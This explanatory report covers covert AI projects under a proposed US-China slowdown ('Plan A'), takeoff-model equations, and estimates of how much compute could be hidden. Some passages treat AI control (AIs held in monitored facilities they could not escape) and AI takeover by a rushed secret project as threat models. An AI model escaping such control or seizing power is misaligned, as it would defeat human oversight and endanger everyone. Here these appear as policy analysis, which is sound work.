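# Covert AI projects in takeoff simulations and the takeover risk estimates drawn from them

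## The problem of a secret AI project under an international slowdown

A covert project is a secret AI development effort, usually by a state, that breaks an agreement limiting AI development. No project meets this definition today, because no government has signed such an agreement. Many proposals for slowing AI down depend on the United States and China promising each other restraint, so each government would have to consider what happens if the other secretly continues development.

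Nobody can observe a secret AI project, so researchers simulate one with a takeoff model, a set of equations that projects AI capability over time from computing power, research labour and algorithmic progress. (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability.) The researchers start with the chips a cheater might hide, calculate the year in which the cheater would reach a dangerous level of capability, and use the result to estimate the probability of a bad outcome. The most developed exercise of this kind accompanies *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

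### Why the speed of a cheater matters

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal, which gives each country time to make its AI systems safe without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead. If that worry returns, the deal loses most of its benefit.

Governments that agree to an AI slowdown still have reasons to run secret projects. A country that exceeds the agreed limit keeps all of the lead it gains over its rival, while the danger from the AI falls on everybody. So a government can sincerely want a limit for both sides and still want its own to be slightly higher. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that fear of AI does not remove this temptation, because governments that think AI very dangerous will agree on a lower cap and then each have the same reason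 to exceed it. Another commenter thought this argument too clever, replying that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would probably be too frightened to run a secret project, and that countries do sometimes keep their word when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

Both were reasoning from general principles, and there is not much evidence to settle the question. There is some evidence that chips can be diverted in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. But the United States imposed those controls on China, so the smuggling is weak evidence about whether Beijing would break a promise of its own.

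If a country cheats on an international slowdown, the harm depends on how fast its secret project progresses. In a hypothetical example, two countries agree in 2030 to hold AI below a certain level until 2040, and one of them secretly keeps enough chips to continue working. If its project needs four years to pass the agreed level, it is ahead by 2034 and has six years to use its lead. If the project needs twelve years, the agreement expires two years before it gets there, and the country has gained very little by cheating. Inspectors and spies also have three times as long to find the slower project. This is why the argument soon moves from the cheater's motives to its rate of progress.

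### Plan A and its alternatives

Plan A's six named authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a named author, gives a fairly full outline of the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

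The scenario begins in the late 2020s, when AI is improving so fast that the American government feels it has lost control of events. The president proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts partly because it shares the worry and partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal is meant to work even if each expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

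New chips are easier to track than chips already in use. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all within reach of one government or the other. The two governments let the factories sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to check. To find chips already in use, investigators look for the high power consumption of large data centres and follow the manufacturers' sales records. This would locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, leaving roughly 1.5% that a determined government could hide. The chips that investigators find go into licensed data centres, which inspectors from the other country may enter and where monitoring equipment records what the machines are doing. Some of that equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander estimates that it is one to two years away.

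The scenario deters open defection more crudely, by putting data centres where the other side could destroy them (American ones in Mongolia, for instance). A country that left the deal would risk losing its chips, but the threat doesn't work against hidden chips because the other side wouldn't know where they are.

After an initial shutdown, both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability together and at the same rate, and the resulting systems are available worldwide. Companies publish their research methods, and regulators try to make progress come mainly from more computing power, because a covert project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. In the mid-2030s the permitted level stops rising, at about the level of the best human experts. The case for safety at that point rests largely on control, meaning that the AIs work inside guarded facilities under constant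 monitoring and could not get out even if they wanted to. Control is not expected to hold against anything much smarter. During the pause, these AIs work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match what people want. Superintelligence follows around 2040, whereas without the deal it would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario.

Alexander gives three reasons for not waiting longer, despite the danger. The first is that agreements decay. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undid them, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The second is that chips and algorithms keep improving. A dangerous system that now needs a data centre the size of a city might one day need only a university's hardware, and then nobody could verify compliance. The third is the hidden 1.5% of hardware. By the plan's estimate, a covert project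 with that much hardware would need something over a decade to give its owners a decisive advantage, and the deal is meant to have done its work before then. The estimate therefore helps to set the length of the whole plan as well as measuring a leftover risk, and if the true figure were five years, the timetable would have to change.

Two of the scenario's other branches serve as comparisons. In Plan D, there is no slowdown, and companies and countries race to superintelligence. In Plan S, or "shut it all down", governments freeze AI capabilities for decades. The authors take Plan S seriously, and one of them wrote in the discussion that it might even be better than Plan A. Their main objection is that the freeze would probably break down eventually. A commenter added that if chip factories kept expanding during the freeze, the race that followed would start with far more hardware and go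 faster.

One author argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, where the legal projects are also growing stronger, but might gain a great deal under Plan S, where the world has given up advanced AI. The author did not think the comparison between the two plans had an obvious answer.

Plan A is a recommendation. The announcement explicitly says that it is not a prediction, only "plausible enough to aim for". The story assumes that the American government makes good decisions, while every other government behaves as the authors think it really would, cheating included. The risk estimates for Plan A in later sections therefore cover what could still go wrong after two governments had agreed to a very ambitious plan and put it into practice. They do not include the chance that the governments would never do so. The dates are also tentative,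 and Alexander reports that the authors would recommend a slower or faster schedule if the balance of risks changed.

### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

In late 2026 the US and Chinese governments are discussing AI, but about much smaller steps than a slowdown. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two governments' statements, printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the Chinese one keeps the ordinary term. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had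 made clear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* for the Institute for Security and Technology.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The most definite result came a day later, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government had explained how this would work in practice by 28 November, according to Udinmwen's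 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

A pledge about who orders an attack does not limit AI capabilities or let inspectors into data centres. On chips, the two countries are, if anything, becoming less cooperative. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad, and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes still open. Under Plan A, both governments would count each other's chips, but the United States is currently trying to stop China from getting advanced ones. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

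### From hidden chips to a probability

The usual unit of computing power in this work is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) converts chips by their processing performance, so a chip with twice the performance of an H100 counts as two H100e. The measure works best for training AI systems, though Dean considers it a good proxy for running them too.

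Capability has no standard unit, so the modellers use milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which AI fully automates the coding work of AI development, with no engineers needed to fill gaps. Next is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Plan A's long pause happens at about this level. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A takeoff model gives a date for each milestone for a project with a given supply of chips, and the gaps between the dates show how fast takeoff is.

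The estimate of danger then goes through four steps:

1. Diverted compute. How many AI chips could a government keep out of the declared and inspected stock and make available to a covert project?
2. Capability path. When would a project with those chips reach AC, TED-AI and ASI? Part of the answer depends on algorithmic leakage, the share of the legal projects' progress that reaches the covert project and is usable by it.
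3. Detection. Would the other side find the project, how soon, and could it do anything about it?
4. Risk. If the project survives long enough, how much does it add to the chance of a disaster?

Overtaking comes between the second and fourth steps, when the covert project's AI becomes more capable than any the deal permits. Whether this happens depends on how fast the covert project advances relative to the legal ceiling. While the ceiling is rising, a slow covert project may fall further behind every year. Once the ceiling stops rising, as it does in Plan A's pause, the project has every further year to catch up. The length of the pause therefore matters a good deal, but descriptions of it differ. Alexander writes of about ten years of work by expert-level AIs, whereas a pause from the mid-2030s to 2040 lasts about five.

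A covert project could lead to three different outcomes. The first is deal breakdown, in which the agreement collapses or seriously decays and the parties may race again. Discovery of the project could cause this, but so could a quarrel unrelated to AI. The second is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. This might happen if the project's builders, hurrying and working with few chips, lost control of their AI. The third is that the project might work as its builders hoped and leave one government dominant over all the others. Many people would consider that a catastrophe, but it is not an AI takeover and should not be included in an estimate of takeover risk unless this is stated.

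The steps also depend on each other, which complicates the arithmetic. A government that hides more chips gets a faster project, but it also has to hide more electricity and more people. Errors also carry forward, so a mistake about the number of chips shifts every later date. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions, calls the scenario's covert project modelling a "current best guess" and says that many on the team had different intuitions while writing it.

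## How takeoff models turn computing power into capability

Forecasting when a given supply of chips will lead to each milestone requires a theory of how AI progress works. A developer uses some of its chips to train its main model and some to run experiments that lead to better training methods. A growing share runs AI systems that write the code for those experiments and help plan them. Better AI therefore helps produce further improvements in AI, and takeoff models differ mostly in how strong this feedback loop is.

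### Davidson's compute-centric model

The basic design goes back to Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020.

Davidson measured the distance in effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer doubles its chips and finds a method that gets the same result with a third of the computation, its effective compute rises sixfold. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute and about three years, which means growth of a little over 21-fold per year. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's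 *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

The growth is so fast because AI automates research. Davidson split software and hardware research into many tasks. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of them, which speeds up the research and raises effective compute further. Diminishing returns slow this growth, since each improvement takes more research than the one before. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

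The main objection is to how Davidson set the far end of the gap, the compute needed for full automation. He estimated it by comparison with the human brain, which may not be a good guide. With his settings, the model gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do everything. Chips and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project now considers benchmark results better evidence than the brain, but it defends the older method because Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used versions of it decades ago and their forecasts have held up surprisingly well.

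*GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, puts the same loop inside a simulated economy, where investors pay for the chips and building more takes time and money. Its median settings give 2034. Neither Davidson nor the GATE team claims to model the period after full automation well, and much of the danger in a secret project lies in that period.

### The equations of the AI Futures Model

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner released the AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead later worked on Plan A, whose takeoff research led to changes in the model.

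The user supplies forecasts of the leading developer's computing power and human workforce. Fixed shares of the compute go to training, experiments and running AI coders. The main output is the rate at which AI speeds up AI research. The modellers describe the milestones for general ability as very rough translations of that output.

Each milestone has an exact test. An Automated Coder, given 5% of a present-day AI company's compute, would get as much coding done as all the company's human coders working without AI. The Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes next, also matches the company's best human at research judgement, using 1% of the compute. A TED-AI, the milestone after that, could take over 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. A superintelligence must lead the best human by twice as much as the best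 human leads the median professional.

Capability at time $t$ is effective compute:

$$E(t) = C_{\text{train}}(t)\,S(t)$$

Here $C_{\text{train}}$ is training compute and $S$ is software efficiency, the factor by which better methods stretch each unit of compute.

The next equations cover coding. The model has a continuous range of coding tasks, each with a label $i$ between 0 and 1, and the work that gets done on task $i$ is

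$$G_i = L_{C,H,i} + \eta_i\,C_{\text{aut},i}$$

where $L_{C,H,i}$ is human labour on the task, $C_{\text{aut},i}$ is the compute running AI coders on it, and $\eta_i$ is the amount of work those coders get out of each unit of compute. For a task that AI cannot yet do, $\eta_i$ is zero. Once $E$ passes the task's threshold $E_i$, it becomes $\eta_{\text{init}}(E/E_i)^{\eta_{\text{slope}}}$, where $\eta_{\text{init}}$ is the AI's efficiency at the threshold and $\eta_{\text{slope}}$ sets how fast it improves afterwards. The share of tasks past their thresholds follows an S-shaped curve that would level off at 105% by default, so AI does eventually automate all coding.

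Total coding labour $L_C$ combines the tasks:

$$L_C = \left(\int_0^1 G_i^{\rho_c}\,di\right)^{1/\rho_c}$$

The exponent $\rho_c$ sets how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. Its default is −2, which means not very well. If AI can do unlimited work on half the tasks and the human coders all move to the other half, coding labour rises only 2.8-fold.

Coding labour and experiment compute together determine experiment throughput $X$, roughly the rate at which the company gets useful experiments done:

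$$X = \left(\alpha\,\tilde C_{\text{xpm}}^{\,\rho_x} + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde L_C^{\,\rho_x}\right)^{1/\rho_x}, \qquad \tilde C_{\text{xpm}} = C_{\text{xpm}}^{\,\zeta}, \qquad \tilde L_C = L_C^{\,\lambda}$$

$C_{\text{xpm}}$ is experiment compute and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is its weight. The exponents $\zeta$ (0.65 by default) and $\lambda$ (about 0.5) produce diminishing returns to adding more of the same input. For instance, four times as many coders working in parallel are worth only twice as much. The parameter $\rho_x$ (median −0.155) governs how far coding can replace compute. At exactly zero, enough of one could make up for any shortage of the other. Even slightly below zero, there is a limit to how much shortage the other can make up for.

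The last ingredient is research taste $T$, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. A median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. AI taste rises with effective compute, and the company replaces its researchers with AI as soon as the AI is better than they are. Taste multiplies throughput to give research effort $RE$, which drives software progress:

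$$RE = T \cdot X, \qquad \dot S = S^{1-\beta}\,RE$$

$\dot S$ is the rate at which software efficiency rises, and $\beta$ is how quickly ideas become harder to find. Economists call this last equation a Jones model, after Charles Jones, who used it to study economic growth. Higher $S$ raises $E$, which automates more coding and improves taste, and the loop repeats.

### One simulated year

An illustrative year shows the equations at work. Let every quantity equal 1 on 1 January, with software efficiency improving at a pace of fivefold a year. The company's compute grows 2.6-fold during the year. Both growth rates come from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), in which Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, built a much smaller alternative to the AI Futures Model. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.63, which means that unlimited coding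 labour would speed up research about twentyfold. (The modellers' 90% range for that speed-up runs from 2 to 201, so twentyfold is somewhere in the middle.)

1. Experiment compute grows 2.6-fold, which after diminishing returns is worth a factor of 1.9.
2. AI takes over more coding tasks and coding labour grows fourfold, which is worth a factor of 2.
3. Throughput therefore rises 1.9-fold.
4. The company's average research taste rises by a fifth, because AI has replaced only its weaker researchers so far. Research effort ends the year at 2.3 times its starting level.
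5. With constant effort, software efficiency would have risen only 3.7-fold, less than its starting pace, because the easy ideas go first. With effort climbing steadily to 2.3, it rises 6.3-fold.
6. Effective compute grows by 2.6 times 6.3, or about 16-fold.

The coding and taste figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The company starts the next year with software improving at a pace of nearly eightfold instead of fivefold, and its higher effective compute lets AI do more coding tasks. The AI's own taste has roughly doubled, though the company will get the full benefit only when AI makes most of the research decisions.

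A better training method doesn't improve capability until someone trains a model with it. The original AI Futures Model left out this delay. The August 2026 version simulates the training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### When taste improves itself

Late in a takeoff, AI coders are plentiful but the company is short of chips, so more coding adds little. Taste can still improve, and it multiplies the value of every experiment. The modellers ask whether improving taste could make progress accelerate without new chips or further gains in coding. They call that case a taste-only singularity.

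Let $m$ be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With chips fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, taste improves faster than ideas become scarce, and progress accelerates. The length of each doubling of research speed relative to the previous one is

$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

Lifland's median values in December 2025 were 0.315 for $\beta$ and 0.248 for $m$, which made $b$ 1.2, so each doubling took 20% longer than the last. The group's earlier attempt, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, had implied a $b$ of about 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 45 months with a $b$ of 1.2 and less than 17 months with a $b$ of 0.7. The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to a lower estimate of how fast taste improves.

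The estimate was very uncertain. In 38% of Lifland's simulations, successive doublings got shorter, and in 17% the acceleration was at least as strong as in the earlier forecast. Simulations without a taste-only singularity still often reached superintelligence, and the median run took five years to get there from the Automated Coder. Those slower runs depend heavily on a growing supply of chips, which a secret project might not have.

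### The forecasts and their revisions

In December 2025 the model gave Lifland a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and partly because training data might run short. The model also gave a 43% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60% because the model leaves out AI's effect on designing and making chips. Kokotajlo wrote that he had limited trust in the model's date for the Automated Coder and even less in its takeoff speed.

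The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published in the spring, moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised the model again, which moved the dates slightly earlier. It also clarified that all its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

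Other researchers have started to build on these numbers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses an AI Futures Project estimate that going from the Automated Coder to TED-AI takes 1.5 years at full speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same estimate in a simulation of deliberate restraint. In that simulation, as in the objection to Plan S, the stock of chips keeps growing during a pause.

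The August revision was partly a response to the most serious criticism of the model. The original version predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa objected that the model has 33 parameters and that changing just one of them, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizon was too poorly defined to determine that parameter's value. The AI Futures Project largely accepted this criticism and added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

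The AI Futures Project favours coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and estimated that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. If the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The starting value is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR considered this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, estimated their own uplift at about 4, though employees of an AI company may well overestimate it.

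All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the modellers found encouraging. This agreement should probably count for less than agreement between three independent forecasts, since the same few people chose the parameters and they concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Kwa's own model is a better check. It has eight parameters, does not use time horizon, and predicts that 99% of AI research will be automated in 2032. But it ends at that point, so it cannot be used to check forecasts of the period between the Automated Coder and superintelligence.

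### Short of chips but not of labour

A government can secretly hire extra researchers more easily than it can secretly build another large data centre. The models therefore need to estimate how much progress slows when compute is scarce but labour is not.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives the harshest answer. In its model, labour has no effect and algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. If compute grows half as fast, algorithms also improve half as fast in the long run, and so time horizons grow half as fast. In the two families of openly available models the paper tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it isn't evidence that researchers don't matter, which the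 paper assumes for simplicity.

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* treated labour as the only input to software progress, so a shortage of experiment compute would not have slowed software research in the model. The AI Futures Model added experiment compute as an input, among other changes, and that addition delayed the forecast for full coding automation by about a year.

The AI Futures Model falls between these two. The table's figures come from that model's throughput equation, using the parameter values from the simulated year. A figure of 1 means the present pace of experiments.

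| Experiment compute | Coding labour as now | 1,000 times more | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1 | 2.9 | 20 |
| One tenth | 0.37 | 0.93 | 4.4 |
| One hundredth | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.99 |

With a tenth of the chips and the same coders, research runs at a bit more than a third of its former pace. Restoring that pace would take about 2,000 times as much coding labour. With a hundredth of the chips, even unlimited coding labour only just makes up the loss. Research taste would have to increase by much less. A project with a tenth of the chips needs 2.7 times the taste to catch up, which is less than the difference between a median researcher and a top one. A project with a hundredth of the chips needs nearly eight times.

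The handicap is also larger than the table shows, because chips matter in two other parts of the model. With the same software, a project with a tenth of the training compute has a tenth of the effective compute, and it can run fewer AI coders.

Kwa's model treats the same problem differently:

$$S'(t) = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\,\zeta}\,S^{1-\beta}$$

$L$ is human labour, $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do, $C$ is compute and $S'(t)$ is the rate of software progress. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ are the returns to labour and to compute, though their values differ from those in the AI Futures Model, and $\beta$ again measures how fast ideas become harder to find. Kwa's ranges put $\zeta$ between about 0.5 and 0.9, so a project with a tenth of the compute works at 13% to 30% of the pace. That is a bigger immediate loss than in the table, but there is no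 ceiling on the pace, so enough extra labour can always make up for it. This would take from 70 times to 20 million times as much labour, depending on the exponents.

Kwa asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model has a ceiling. Lifland replied, roughly, that without one, infinite compute would give infinite progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which is implausible. Kwa did not find this so implausible, and added that the choice hardly affects the results because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period. That argument is reasonable for a leading company whose chips and AI workers grow together. It works less well for a project with 1% of a leading company's chips, because its starting ratio differs by a further factor of 100.

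Nobody has observed AI research in which labour is abundant relative to compute. One way to estimate how well labour replaces compute is to check whether AI companies buy more chips per researcher when researchers become relatively more expensive. But larger models also need larger experiments, which raises the number of chips per researcher regardless of price. The AI Futures Project instead bases its values for this substitution on estimates of what human researchers would do with ten times the compute or with unlimited coding help. A superhuman researcher might find ways to learn as much from smaller experiments, and Lifland shortened his takeoff forecast partly because a project with plenty of labour could move to research that needs fewer chips.

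A thought experiment also casts doubt on the idea of a fixed ceiling. In a world with our chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal, someone could fit the same kind of equation and conclude that even billions of superintelligences would speed up research only by some modest factor. Yet ordinary companies in our world are already far ahead of that lone researcher. The height of the ceiling depends on whether research today is short of labour or chips, which the modellers have to guess.

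Labour faces a separate limit because some work has to happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* shows that limits on how far research can be split among simulated researchers may slow an explosion of progress or even prevent it. The AI Futures Model represents this limit with the exponent $\lambda$. Epoch AI points out that a more intelligent AI could still speed up progress through better research taste, without more copies.

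### Evidence on ideas and taste

Whether takeoff is fast depends on how $\beta$ compares with $m$, and there has been more data on $\beta$. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Davidson and Daniel Eth, found that recent software improvement had probably outpaced growth in the number of researchers, which suggests that automated research could accelerate without more chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* responds that such work has relied on flawed data and models, and that this is why experts still disagree so widely. The criticism also applies to the AI Futures Model because it uses the same Jones equation.

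The modellers originally based $m$ on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills. In December 2025, Kokotajlo did not expect much new evidence on takeoff speed within a year. Some arrived in October 2026, when *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported the first direct measurement of AI's taste in experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn created eight AI research problems. To separate planning from programming, they had the model under test propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They counted a model as having twice the expert's research taste if it reached the expert's score in half the computing time.

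The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Leading models' scores had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August parameters. This raised the model's estimated chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

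Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and their results give reasons for caution. The problems came with quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, two models' taste scores fell by about half. The quality of the final results, ignoring computing time, showed no acceleration and doubled only every 14.6 months. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature. The test also leaves out choosing which problem to work on, which is a large part of what people mean by taste.

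The scores also don't translate directly into the taste that, in the table, would make up for a project's missing chips. A score of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same chip, which differs from getting it in the same time with half the chips.

Putting the same data into a different model gives a less dramatic result. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask when AI could keep algorithmic progress accelerating without outside help. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. For this to happen, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 17%. They estimated the actual effect at about 9%, but left taste for later work. When Jaffe and Sherburn added taste, progress became self-sustaining over most of the plausible range if AI directs every experiment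 and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in the range once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

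## How much computing power a covert project could hold

Plan A's covert project supplement estimates that if China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, which leaves roughly a 10% chance that the true figure is above 1.4%.

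The estimate applies only if China tries to run a secret project, and one of the modellers thinks the chance of either government trying may be low. It also assumes that the Americans carry out Plan A's policies competently and that the Chinese are competent at diverting chips. The Americans might have strong suspicions long before they had "unambiguous evidence". The same modeller guesses that a secret American project could obtain a similar share, but the team looked at that case less closely.

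### Reconciling the figures

Several other numbers for this stock come from the July 2026 version of the scenario, which has since been revised. The table puts them all on one scale, using a world stock of 300 million H100e.

| Figure | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% interval | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| The scenario's covert branch | 500,000 | 0.17% |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.5% |
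| Top of the 80% interval | 4.2 million | 1.4% |
| Untraced chips, if inspectors trace 98.5% | 4.5 million | 1.5% |

The 300 million comes from the median, which some people quote as 0.5% of world compute and others as 1.5 million H100e. If both are right, the world stock is

$$\frac{1.5\ \text{million}}{0.005} = 300\ \text{million H100e}$$

One of the modellers has given a lower figure, about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, the year in which the AI Futures Project places the deal. The difference is small given how fast the stock grows. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the stock would have to roughly double every year to reach 200 million three years later. At that pace it would pass 300 million about seven months into 2029, so the two figures agree if the deal begins around then.

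The covert branch is a single scenario in which the secret project has 500,000 H100e. That is a third of the median of 1.5 million, so treating the branch as typical would underestimate the project's size. About half of the 200 million legal chips do AI research, so the legal projects have some 200 research chips for every chip in the covert project. The median does not account for the possibility that the other side discovers the project later.

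The claim that inspectors could trace 98.5% of chips is cautious, because it leaves 1.5% untraced, just above the top of the interval. In the median case, they would trace 99.5%. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, say that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1% isn't necessarily secret, since a chip can be in a small data centre without being hidden.

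In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies the 98.5% to China's own chips, but the supplement's interval is a share of the world's chips. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 9% of the world stock. If it still had 9% when the deal began, 1.5% of world compute would be about a sixth of all Chinese compute, which sounds much harder to hide than 1.5% of it. Even the median of 0.5% of world compute would be about one-eighteenth of China's.

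### How estimators look for missing chips

Nobody can count hidden chips directly, so estimators subtract. Sales and production records show how many chips the factories made. The estimator takes away the chips in known data centres and the chips that owners have scrapped, and whatever is left has no explanation yet:

$$U = P - L - F$$

Here $P$ is production, $L$ is the chips that inspectors have located, $F$ is the chips that have failed and $U$ is the unexplained remainder. For example, if factories have made 300 million H100e, inspectors have located 297 million and owners have scrapped 1.2 million, then 1.8 million are unexplained. But if the production count could be wrong by 1% in either direction, the true remainder could be anywhere from zero to 4.8 million. A covert project of the median size in Plan A is equivalent to an error of half a percent in the records, and few industries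 keep records that accurate.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with deep ties to China, shows how much an estimate of unaccounted-for chips can change. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that when Nvidia audited the company at the American government's request, the auditors found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000, more than a third of the total. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, which would leave almost none unaccounted for, but it did not say how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia is not a neutral auditor because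 it sold the chips.

Estimators can also check whether a buyer had enough data centre capacity for its chips. In one alleged smuggling case, a company in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that those servers would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This makes it unlikely that all the servers stayed in Thailand, though it doesn't show where they went.

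*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has consistently found that more chips leave the supply chain than are installed in data centres outside China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses customs data to show that China reports receiving servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending.

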